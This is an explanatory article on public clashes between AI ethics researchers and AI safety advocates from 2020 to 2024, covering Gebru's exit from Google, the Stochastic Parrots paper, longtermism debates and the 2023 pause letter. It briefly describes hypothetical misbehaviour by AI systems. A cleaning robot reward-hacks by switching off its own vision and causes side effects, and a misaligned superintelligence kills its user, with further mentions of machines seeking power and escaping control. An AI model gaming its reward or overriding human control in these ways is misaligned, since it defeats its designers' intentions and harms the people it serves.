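# Clashes between AI ethics researchers and AI safety advocates on Twitter, 2020–2024

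## The two communities and the platform they shared

Between 2020 and 2024, two groups worried about artificial intelligence argued in public, with much of the argument taking place on Twitter, which became X in July 2023. One group works on AI ethics, which covers research and advocacy on the harms of AI systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance, poor labour conditions and a lack of accountability. The other works on AI safety, which here means keeping advanced AI under human control and preventing catastrophe.

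An outsider might take AI ethics researchers and AI safety advocates for allies, or for one group. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who took leave from the University of Texas to work on safety at OpenAI, said in a November 2022 talk that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonymous. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, a mathematician who places himself nearer to the safety side, quotes the line in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) and calls it overly pointed, though truer than one might wish.

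### Where AI ethics came from

In December 2014 Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran a one-day workshop at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in Montreal. In their announcement, NIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2014), they described "growing anxieties" about machine learning's role in decisions on employment, healthcare, education and policing. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who attended, had left a job in 2011 to study these questions when, as far as she knew, nobody else was thinking about them. She wrote on her blog, in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), that she was "super excited that this workshop happened at all".

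The annual workshop grew into a conference, which first met in February 2018 at New York University's law school. The press release for FAT* (2018), as the conference was then called, forecast more than 450 attendees from computing, law, the social sciences and public policy. One of the two prize-winning papers examined a tool that helped Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls to its child-maltreatment hotline. The tool is typical of what the field studies, in that a known agency was already using it and its use affected particular families. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019 and took its present name, FAccT (for fairness, accountability and transparency), just after the 2020 meeting, according to the historical note that ACM FAccT keeps above that press release. ACM FAccT's statement of purpose lists credit, insurance, parole and immigration among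 the decisions at stake, and warns that algorithms can entrench bias and make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, but also to critical theory, which studies how institutions and ideas keep some groups in power over others, and to science and technology studies, which looks at technical systems as products of the societies that build them. This background affects how researchers interpret a system's failures. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a field in which biased outputs are usually attributed to social arrangements that a program has absorbed and now applies at scale, rather than to a bug in that program. Since a technical fix alone is not enough on this view, the field also calls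 for regulation and for the people affected to have a say in the design.

Members of the community disagreed among themselves well before they clashed with AI safety advocates. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 224 papers from the conference's first four years and found that fairness and machine learning were the dominant topics. Some members complained that mathematical definitions of fairness were crowding out the governance of AI, and that industry had too large a role (Google and Facebook had both helped to pay for the 2018 meeting). Part of the study relies on a survey that only 60 of 918 people answered. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67 percent chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian".

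### Where AI safety came from

AI safety began further from any working product than AI ethics did. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that first aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to the institute's own history, Yudkowsky concluded within about three years that such a machine might not share human values. The institute turned to that problem, now called alignment. From 2006 Yudkowsky also wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, morality and AI, which led to the online forum LessWrong. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

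The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted dangers by scope, from personal to global, and by intensity, from endurable to terminal. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom meant the category to be narrow. He excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons because humanity could recover from it, and wrote that the worst wars and epidemics so far, though tragic for those involved, were "mere ripples" from the standpoint of the species. Bristow and colleagues point out that people in AI ethics use "existential" more broadly, for threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

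Bostrom also counts a disaster as a risk without proof that it could happen. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk of its day because people have to act on the best estimate they have at the time. His list of possible disasters included a "badly programmed superintelligence", a machine far beyond human intellect with the wrong goals. In his example, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

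It took *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to turn worries of this kind into a research programme for engineers. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when designers specify the wrong objective, neglect the learning process or make some other mistake in building the system. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

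- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to the mess.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to rule on every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It experiments with mopping, which is fine until it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
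- **Distributional shift.** What it learned in an office proves dangerous on a factory floor.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is not hostile towards the ethics camp. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they "strongly support" work on fairness and privacy. They also wrote that one can discuss accidents without invoking superintelligence, since such extreme scenarios tend to produce imprecise speculation.

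### Effective altruism, longtermism and the money

Much of the money for this work came from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's introduction, describes a search for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. That search has led followers to malaria nets, pandemic preparation and the treatment of farm animals, as well as to AI. The case for working on alignment relies on the problem being neglected. The introduction puts the number of people working on it at a few thousand, compared with hundreds of thousands or more who make AI systems more powerful.

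Some effective altruists are also longtermists. The definition of longtermism still in use comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. In its revised form, his *'Longtermism'* (2019) defines it as the view that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". Strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority. The argument is roughly that a life matters equally whenever it takes place, that far more people may live in the future than have lived so far, and that some present choices, above all those that bear on human survival, can affect how their lives go. The argument depends heavily on giving every century equal weight, and longtermists reject discounting harms because they happen later. At a discount of 3 percent a year, an injury 500 years from now would count for less than a millionth of the same injury today, and the size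 of the future would hardly matter.

People can fear advanced AI without any of this. Häggström notes that by 2024 many forecasts of the time until the critical breakthrough had shrunk from decades to single-digit years. Someone who expects a catastrophe within the decade has enough reason to worry about people alive today.

AI safety attracted large donations for so small a field. According to *Doomsday to Utopia*, ITPro Today's April 2023 guide to the AI factions, Open Philanthropy gave Yudkowsky's institute about $14.8 million in five grants between 2016 and 2020. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The investor Peter Thiel had earlier given the institute $1.6 million. Cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, another big donor to AI safety, shut down when his company went bankrupt. On the AI ethics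 side, the same guide names Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, as a leading voice. It also cites the researchers Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji, who wrote that much of the crucial work on the failures of language models came from scholars of colour, many of them Black women, and from underfunded junior researchers.

### One hiring tool, two sets of questions

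Amazon's experimental hiring software illustrates the difference. In 2014 a team at the company began building software to score job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported the story for Reuters, citing five people who knew the project. The models learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. They marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to ignore those terms, but this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate against women in other ways, and the company had disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

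For someone in AI ethics, the trouble starts with using past CVs as the standard. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union wrote that software looking for CVs like the old ones is all but certain to reproduce the existing workforce. She also told Dastin that suing an employer over automated hiring could be very hard, because applicants might never know that software had turned them down. The questions are therefore whose interests the tool serves and who answers for it. Even if the software had picked exactly the people Amazon wanted, one could still ask whether Amazon's wishes should settle the matter and where a rejected woman could appeal.

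An AI safety researcher sees that the designers wanted good engineers but had the models look for applicants who resembled earlier ones. Correcting how the models treated the word "women's" has the same weakness as penalizing the cleaning robot only for breaking one particular vase, since the office contains many other things it could break. Amazon noticed the fault and could shut the project down. The safety researcher wants to know how designers could make a far more capable system do what they intended, once it can act in the world instead of ranking CVs and can pursue a flawed goal with more ingenuity than they have.

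Roytburg and Miller describe the contrast as one between control and justice, which seems about right for this case. The two outlooks also differ on the risks of systems that only give a recommendation to a human user. Amodei and colleagues wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that such systems typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm". Hiring and parole scores are recommendations of this kind, and much of the research at FAccT exists because researchers there think such scores do serious harm.

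### Rough labels

The names "AI ethics" and "AI safety" describe the two communities poorly. Bristow and colleagues object that "ethics" suits longtermism equally well, since longtermism is a position in moral philosophy. They also object that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing system does not threaten the safety of the people it targets. The common alternatives, "near-term" and "long-term", are also inaccurate, because bias will not go away soon and some safety researchers expect dangerous systems within years.

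Many people fit neither label. The guide in ITPro Today lists four factions and places Yudkowsky among the "doomers", separate from AI safety proper. Bristow and colleagues consider the two camps a false binary and add open-source developers, regulators, security professionals and the accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Still, people used the labels for themselves and their opponents, and the quarrels are hard to follow without them.

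### Twitter

Machine-learning researchers had a practical reason to check Twitter every day, because new papers circulated there. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, two accounts with large followings that mostly post links to new research. The accounts shared half of the papers within a day of their first appearance online. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for similar papers from the same year and venue. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. Part of the gap could come from the two men choosing better papers. When Weissburg and colleagues used peer-review scores to correct for hidden differences in quality, the estimated effect shrank but did not disappear.

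The two communities also talked on Twitter. Nature, reporting on scientists' unease in the weeks after Elon Musk took over the company in late 2022, called the platform their "sounding board, megaphone and common room". It may have been one of the few places that AI ethics and AI safety shared. AI ethics researchers presented their work at FAccT, while AI safety had LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and Bristow and colleagues observe that in many cases the two communities had never interacted substantively. On Twitter, members of one community could reply to members of the other within minutes, in front of both audiences.

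In these years, most Twitter users could write at most 280 characters in a post, or tweet. To make a longer argument, they wrote a thread, a chain of tweets meant to be read in order, though any tweet in it could be shared on its own. A reply appeared beneath the tweet it answered. A quote tweet reposted someone else's tweet with a comment on top and went to the reposter's followers, many of whom had never heard of the original author and saw the tweet and the criticism together. By default, Twitter ranked the feed by engagement rather than time, putting first the tweets its software predicted would draw the most likes, reposts and replies, including angry ones.

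## The first clashes, 2020 to 2022

On 2 December 2020 Timnit Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had pushed her out as co-lead of its Ethical AI team. She and her managers had spent two weeks arguing over a paper on the risks of large language models, the type of software that later powered ChatGPT. Her dispute then was with Google, but within two years she was also writing against effective altruism and the AI safety research it funded.

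### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text, for example by estimating which word is likely to come next. These systems were growing fast. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and her co-authors reviewed earlier findings, without running new experiments, and asked whether the benefits of this growth outweighed the drawbacks.

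"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discussed the energy used to train language models. It cited an estimate that training a single model, including a compute-intensive automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about five tonnes a year for an average person. Training a basic version of BERT once took roughly the energy of a flight across the United States. The paper's main complaint was that the people harmed by climate change were often not the people the models served. It gave the example of the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, and noted that nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

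The next problem was the text itself, because even a very large sample of the internet does not represent humanity fairly. OpenAI had gathered the training data for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were under 30. Cleaning the data can make the skew worse. Another dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, and so lost pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another. Bender and colleagues recommended collecting only as much text as a team could document, a rule that would probably have prevented GPT-3 if applied strictly.

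"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its argument that a language model stitches together word sequences from its training data "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by probability). Readers supply the meaning because they look for an intention behind any fluent sentence. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", an error that might have raised suspicion if the translation had been less fluent.

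The paper's most disputable claim is that no understanding takes place. It rests on a theoretical argument that nobody can learn meaning from text alone, and on evidence that the models of the day had passed language tests by exploiting accidental clues. The practical warnings do not depend on this claim, since a fluent mistranslation can get someone arrested whether or not the software understands Arabic.

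The paper does not list machines escaping human control among its risks, but several of its proposals would have suited a safety researcher. These include watermarks for machine-written text and "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. The pause letter of March 2023 cited the paper in support of its case.

### Two accounts of an exit

Simonite (2021) reconstructed the dispute for Wired in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, had known about the paper since October and told Gebru he "would definitely learn from reading it". In late November a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, ordered her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names by the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had a document listing the objections, but Kacholia had told him only to read it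 aloud. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply that asked how she might revise the paper. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she had complied.

Gebru tweeted about "censorship and intimidation" of AI ethics researchers, and on the Tuesday she sent two emails. In the first, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and if it promised a more open process in future. Otherwise she would leave once she had made sure her team could cope. The second went to an internal list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI lab. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. Gebru advised her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because Google's leaders were not held accountable for the results, and she accused the company of "silencing marginalized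 voices". Kacholia replied the next day that Google would not meet the conditions and that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, citing parts of the second email as conduct unfit for a Google manager.

Dean told staff that Google accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru wrote on Twitter, "I hadn't resigned" (quoted in *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google*, Fabiani, 2020). The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that she had threatened to leave. But someone who sets conditions and offers to work out a departure date has not yet left, and Kacholia cited the email to the women's list as a reason for ending her employment sooner. That looks more like a dismissal than an accepted resignation.

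The accounts of the review are harder to reconcile. According to Dean, the authors shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and submitted it without waiting for comments. Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the project before starting it, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates. Both accounts could be true if she gave early notice informally and filed the finished text late. Simonite reports that the paper passed internal review before anyone objected.

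Dean complained that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Simonite found that many AI researchers thought this a strange reason to suppress the paper, because a missing citation normally leads to a revision. Reviewers for FAccT, the fairness conference, accepted it. *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, called the paper so bland that Google's objection was hard to understand, but warned that Simonite seemed to rely mostly on Gebru's side. Some employees suspected that Google objected because the work was too closely tied to search and advertising, where the company makes its money. Others blamed a turf war with rival teams. It remains unclear who made the decision and why.

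Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and a co-author of the paper (as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"), lost her job next. She had written a script to search her work email for notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender.

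### What Twitter added in 2020

The quarrel started in meetings, emails and internal mailing lists, but Twitter allowed Gebru to get her version out first. The next day, Kahn (2020) took Gebru's account from her tweets for a Fortune story, *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*. Dean wrote to staff that morning, partly to correct what he called "speculation and misunderstanding on social media". When the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent staff a message of regret the following week, Gebru answered him in a thread. Columbia Journalism Review quoted her telling him not to paint her as an "angry Black woman", and noted her complaint that he had apologised only for how things had turned out.

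Google's managers seem to have worried about publicity from the start. The company told Simonite that they were not more open about their objections partly because they feared Gebru would spread them inside Google. The secrecy then became one of her main grievances.

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called Gebru's dismissal "unprecedented research censorship", according to MIT Technology Review. Nine Democratic members of Congress wrote to Pichai. FAccT's organisers dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, who studies AI's social effects at the University of Western Ontario, turned down $60,000 from Google.

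### Her opponents at the time

Gebru's opponents in this episode were executives and some machine-learning colleagues who disliked her manner or her conclusions. In the summer of 2020, a Google researcher posted enthusiastically about a new text generator on an internal list. Gebru replied with a warning that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. When others ignored her message and carried on, she called that a common and toxic pattern. One colleague told Simonite that disputes like this made people avoid her or certain technical subjects. Gebru thought the argument was heated but useful.

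Readers of Language Log argued over the same point. One said that engineers with honest technical doubts had good reason to fear being accused of racism or sued if they voiced them. Another replied that Gebru could document her claims, while Google had published nothing to show she was wrong.

Researchers with no visible stake in the extinction debate also criticized the paper itself. *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) urged researchers not to follow Gebru and Bender. But it granted that nobody can explain in human terms how language models reach their output, and that misuse would probably grow without the kind of questions Bender and her colleagues had asked.

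None of these accounts describes AI safety advocates as Gebru's adversaries, and some people close to AI safety took her side. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell as unfair and as a sign of how much unaccountable power a few firms held. Its author thought they should get as much support as possible.

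### Torres and the case against longtermism

After the 2016 NIPS conference, where she counted six Black people among some 8,500 attendees, Gebru wrote on Facebook that she was not worried about machines taking over the world but about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community". She was criticizing her field in general, whereas Émile Torres chose a more specific target.

Torres had been a longtermist and had defended the view in a book and dozens of articles. In Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*, Torres recalls having been a "true believer" until about the end of 2019. In July 2021, Current Affairs published the first of Torres's two attacks, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*. It opens with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to AI safety, who had told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway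 scenario".

Later that year, Torres published a second, longer essay, *Against longtermism*, in the magazine Aeon, calling the view "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres argued that if humanity's potential over trillions of years counts above all, then a disaster matters mainly for its effect on that potential. A climate catastrophe that cut the population by three quarters for two thousand years would be a blip, so long as people recovered. Torres compared it to a man of 90 having stubbed his toe at the age of two, and cited Bostrom's remark that the worst wars and epidemics were "mere ripples" as evidence that leading longtermists think this way. Torres concluded that people who hold such a view will be relaxed about harms to anyone alive now, and may come to tolerate or even cause them.

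Longtermists replied that Torres had quoted selectively. The Aeon essay quotes a line in which Bostrom gives the fight against existential risk all of the top four places on a list of priorities. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* points out that the original sentence begins by limiting the claim to standard utilitarians, who judge acts only by the total well-being they produce. Leaving out that qualifier turned a statement of what follows from one moral theory into a general instruction. In *Remarks about longtermism*, an employee of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, objected to another claim, that it is "difficult to overstate" how influential longtermism has become, and said that its influence was easy to overstate.

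The complaint about the missing qualifier is fair, but Torres's argument still works against strong longtermism. MacAskill's weaker version leaves room for other priorities, so its followers can consider a drowned country terrible in itself. Even a complete refutation of longtermism would not address the fear that AI will harm people alive today.

### The January 2022 thread

In January 2022, people in a Twitter conversation agreed that comparisons between sentient machines and disabled people were harmful. Gebru followed it with a thread criticizing longtermism and AI safety as a field, in which she quoted the Aeon essay. The forum post that defended her over Google also quotes blunter tweets of hers, about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit" and about Silicon Valley effective altruists who persuade themselves that exploiting people is the best thing they could be doing.

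Somebody posted about the thread on the Effective Altruism Forum and asked for a kind and thoughtful reply, adding that personal attacks on a respected researcher would make the movement look bad. A member of the movement had already replied on Twitter, conceding that people should also work on the present harms of technology. Some forum users liked this reply.

Another commenter thought it conceded too much. This commenter saw strong arguments that the present harms of technology were vastly overstated, and thought no credible cost-benefit analysis was likely to rank them above global poverty, factory farming or existential risk. The commenter wanted a polite but firm defence instead of concessions that would never satisfy Gebru. Effective altruists routinely compare causes this way, and people who work on malaria or animal welfare hear similar verdicts about their own fields. But to someone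 who studies wrongful arrests, such a ranking is hard to distinguish from indifference.

A third user complained that critics kept attacking a position nobody held. This user had read a lot by longtermists and had never seen one seriously propose reducing the risk of extinction by a tiny fraction instead of lifting a billion people out of poverty.

### FTX and the Wired article

In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute to work free of both technology companies and military funders. In The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she said that companies were racing to build larger language models "for no reason" and called for a law requiring them to prove they had tested for harm. She also objected to calling the models intelligent, because this lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". Unlike most AI safety researchers,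 she thought the danger in talk of powerful machines was that it made their makers harder to hold responsible.

Effective altruism was attracting more scrutiny too. In October 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* described how a candidate with a longtermist platform lost a congressional primary in Oregon after locals grew suspicious of his expensive advertising and the cryptocurrency money they believed was behind him. Weeks later Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX went bankrupt, and the movement lost one of its largest funders.

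Gebru's Wired article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, came out on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it she argued that effective altruism's money was speeding up the harm the movement claimed to prevent. Effective altruists had decided that an AI apocalypse was the world's most pressing problem. Wealthy people who shared that worry, or who hoped for a benevolent superhuman machine, funded organisations to build one safely. OpenAI began with $1 billion pledged by backers including Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, and its GPT-3 set off the race to build ever larger models. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff as a safety company, had raised $704 million, most of it from donors close to effective altruism, including Bankman-Fried. His FTX Future Fund was also advertised as the sponsor of a safety workshop at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) that offered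 $100,000 in prizes for papers, a sum Gebru had not seen in any academic discipline.

She contrasted these sums with the products already in use. Meta had just withdrawn the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in which researchers got it to produce articles on the benefits of eating crushed glass. She pointed to Te Hiku Media as an alternative, which builds language tools for te reo Māori under a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit first from their own data.

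Gebru's best point is that organisations founded in the name of safety had themselves built some of the most powerful models. Many people who fear extinction from AI make the same complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic. Her article is weaker when it assigns responsibility. Musk and Thiel had spoken at effective altruist conferences, but that does not make the movement responsible for everything they funded. In one of Gebru's examples, OpenAI dropped its limits on sharing realistic generated faces after start-ups such as Stability AI had mocked such rules as "paternalistic". She does not connect Stability AI with effective altruism, and the pressure she describes is ordinary competition. The collapse of FTX showed how much of the field had relied on one man's fortune, but it has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

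In the article, Gebru now presented "Stochastic Parrots" as a warning about a race, started by OpenAI, to build superhuman AI. She mentioned Google, which had forced her out over the paper in 2020, only in passing.

Forum users again disagreed about how to respond. The person who posted the article suggested building a database of misinformation about the movement in major news outlets. Another user called such articles obviously stupid and written in bad faith, but argued that a database would waste time and put off careful readers. The most constructive reply came from a user who thought Gebru was wrong about the money but right about much else. This user listed problems worth solving by her standards, including AI's carbon emissions and the exploitation of workers who prepare its data, and suggested that working on them would be the best rebuttal.

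### Was the hostility one-sided?

In a separate forum discussion about why the two communities got on so badly, one commenter claimed that the hostility came mostly from well-known AI ethics researchers attacking AI safety, while AI safety researchers were neutral or positive about AI ethics. Another participant also said they had seen no animosity from the longtermist side.

There is some support for this. Amodei and colleagues had endorsed work on fairness in 2016, and nothing in the forum exchanges about Gebru is as scornful as her tweets. But the commenter was reporting an impression, and others had a different one. One person replied that AI safety posts usually treated fairness research as somewhere between useless and very slightly good. The commenter accepted that this might be the average tone online, but added that many people who worried about advanced AI wanted a truce.

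The same commenter also explained why ethics researchers might feel under attack even if safety researchers were polite. Mainstream machine-learning researchers with no interest in extinction criticised ethics researchers harshly and, the commenter thought, usually unfairly. Popular writers close to AI safety, such as the blogger Scott Alexander, also criticised them, and anonymous Twitter accounts were vicious. Ethics researchers could reasonably connect these critics with the safety community and respond by attacking the wrong people.

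Gebru made her harshest remarks on Twitter, where anyone could read and repost them, while the dismissive comments about her field were mostly on a forum where effective altruists wrote for one another and a calm tone was the norm. People can courteously rank someone's life's work near the bottom, so counting insults will tend to make the forum look like the friendlier side.

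## The March 2023 pause letter and the reply from authors it cited

In March 2023, four months after Timnit Gebru's Wired article, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit on the AI safety side, was founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks. Its letter cited Gebru's paper "Stochastic Parrots" in support of the pause. Within days, Gebru and her three listed co-authors publicly rejected the letter, although they agreed with several of its measures.

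### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March but drew wide notice only from the 28th. The institute wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that every major developer joined. If the labs could not agree on one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

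The institute also wanted developers and governments to speed up work on regulation. Its proposals included a dedicated AI regulator, tracking of very large pools of computing power, watermarks to help distinguish real from synthetic media, audits and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, public funding for technical safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Several of these would apply equally to chatbots already in use and to later ones.

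One passage of the letter consisted of four questions, about machines flooding "our information channels with propaganda and untruth", automating all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", developing nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and losing control of civilisation. Propaganda, lost jobs and damage to democracy were the main present harms in the letter. It contained nothing about discrimination, surveillance, the workers who label training data or the energy that training consumes. Bias and energy use had taken up much of "Stochastic Parrots", so its authors could easily see which of their concerns the institute had left out.

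### The first footnote

The letter opens by claiming that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and cites "extensive research" as support. A footnote lists twelve works alphabetically by author, so "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", listed under Emily Bender's name, comes first. The other works include Bostrom's book on superintelligence, a book by Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute, and several works on machines that seek power or defeat their designers' intentions. The list also includes a survey of the social harms of language models and a study of their effect on jobs.

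"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" supports the letter's claim about risk but not its claim about "human-competitive intelligence". Bender, Gebru and their co-authors did warn that language models put people at risk, but they used the word "parrots" to deny that the models understand anything. The citation might seem fair if "human-competitive" means only that GPT-4 does some tasks as well as people do, which is roughly how the letter's second paragraph uses the word, but "intelligence" and the phrase "digital minds" a few lines later make that reading hard to sustain. The Future of Life Institute could easily have cited the paper for its actual subject, the dangers of ever-larger models.

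### Real and false names

The institute approached hundreds of researchers and collected their signatures weeks before publication, according to *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study by two MIT students who later interviewed some of the signatories. Someone shared the letter on social media while it was still under a press embargo, and people began signing it with names that were not their own.

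Brandon Gorrell of Pirate Wires reported that Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, headed the list of signatories before the embargo ended, so Altman seemed to be calling on his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, an officer of the institute, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name then appeared again, as did the rapper Ja Rule's. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also reported false signatures for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. The institute stopped displaying new signatures until it could verify them. The letter drew much of its authority from its signatories, and for a day or two nobody could be sure who they were, though this did not weaken the case for a pause.

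The real signatories included Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) appeared in Fortune early on Wednesday 29 March. By Friday the count had passed 1,800, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and the institute's page now shows 31,810. Struckman and Kupiec report more than 50,000 within two months, a figure that may include names the institute never verified.

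At a press conference on the Wednesday, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had also signed, defended the letter in terms Gebru might have used. Bengio spoke of a dangerous concentration of power and said the way companies were developing these tools conflicted with democratic values. Tegmark said the worst case was that humans would gradually lose control of civilisation, but he described the current risk as losing control to "a bunch of unelected people in tech companies".

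### Bender's thread

That week Bender went through the letter on Twitter, posting a screenshot of each passage with her comments. She called it "dripping with #AIhype", the critics' term for exaggerated claims about what AI can do, including warnings. Nobody had built a "digital mind", she wrote, or was in the process of building one. She argued that OpenAI could control ChatGPT well enough by not offering it to the public as a source of information, and that researchers would understand such systems better if the labs disclosed their training data and design. As evidence that AI was becoming human-competitive, the institute had cited a Microsoft paper on "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, which she called a speculative fiction novella, and OpenAI's own report, which she called ad copy.

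Emily Bender pointed out that she and her co-authors had criticised the rush to larger models in late 2020. They had written about companies gaining power, the reproduction of systems of oppression, and damage to the natural world and to the supply of reliable information. Vice quoted her as saying that the risks "have never been about 'too powerful AI'".

Her answers to the institute's individual proposals were less hostile than that suggests:

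| In the letter | Bender's answer |
|---|---|
| Concern about propaganda and untruth | Glad to see the question asked |
| More accurate, transparent and interpretable systems | Agreed |
| "Aligned" and "loyal" systems | Rejected: "aligned" was a codeword for fantasies about human-level AI, and "loyal" suggested a sentient being |
| Watermarks and records of where media come from | Agreed, and it should always be obvious when text or images are synthetic |
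| Liability for "AI-caused harm" | Agreed, provided it falls on the people and companies who deploy the software |
| Public funding for technical AI safety research | Public funding, yes, but with priority for fields outside computer science that study the effects of these systems |

She was lukewarm about the six-month pause itself. She compared it to a truce among the labs and thought that people who believed they were building real AI might consider one.

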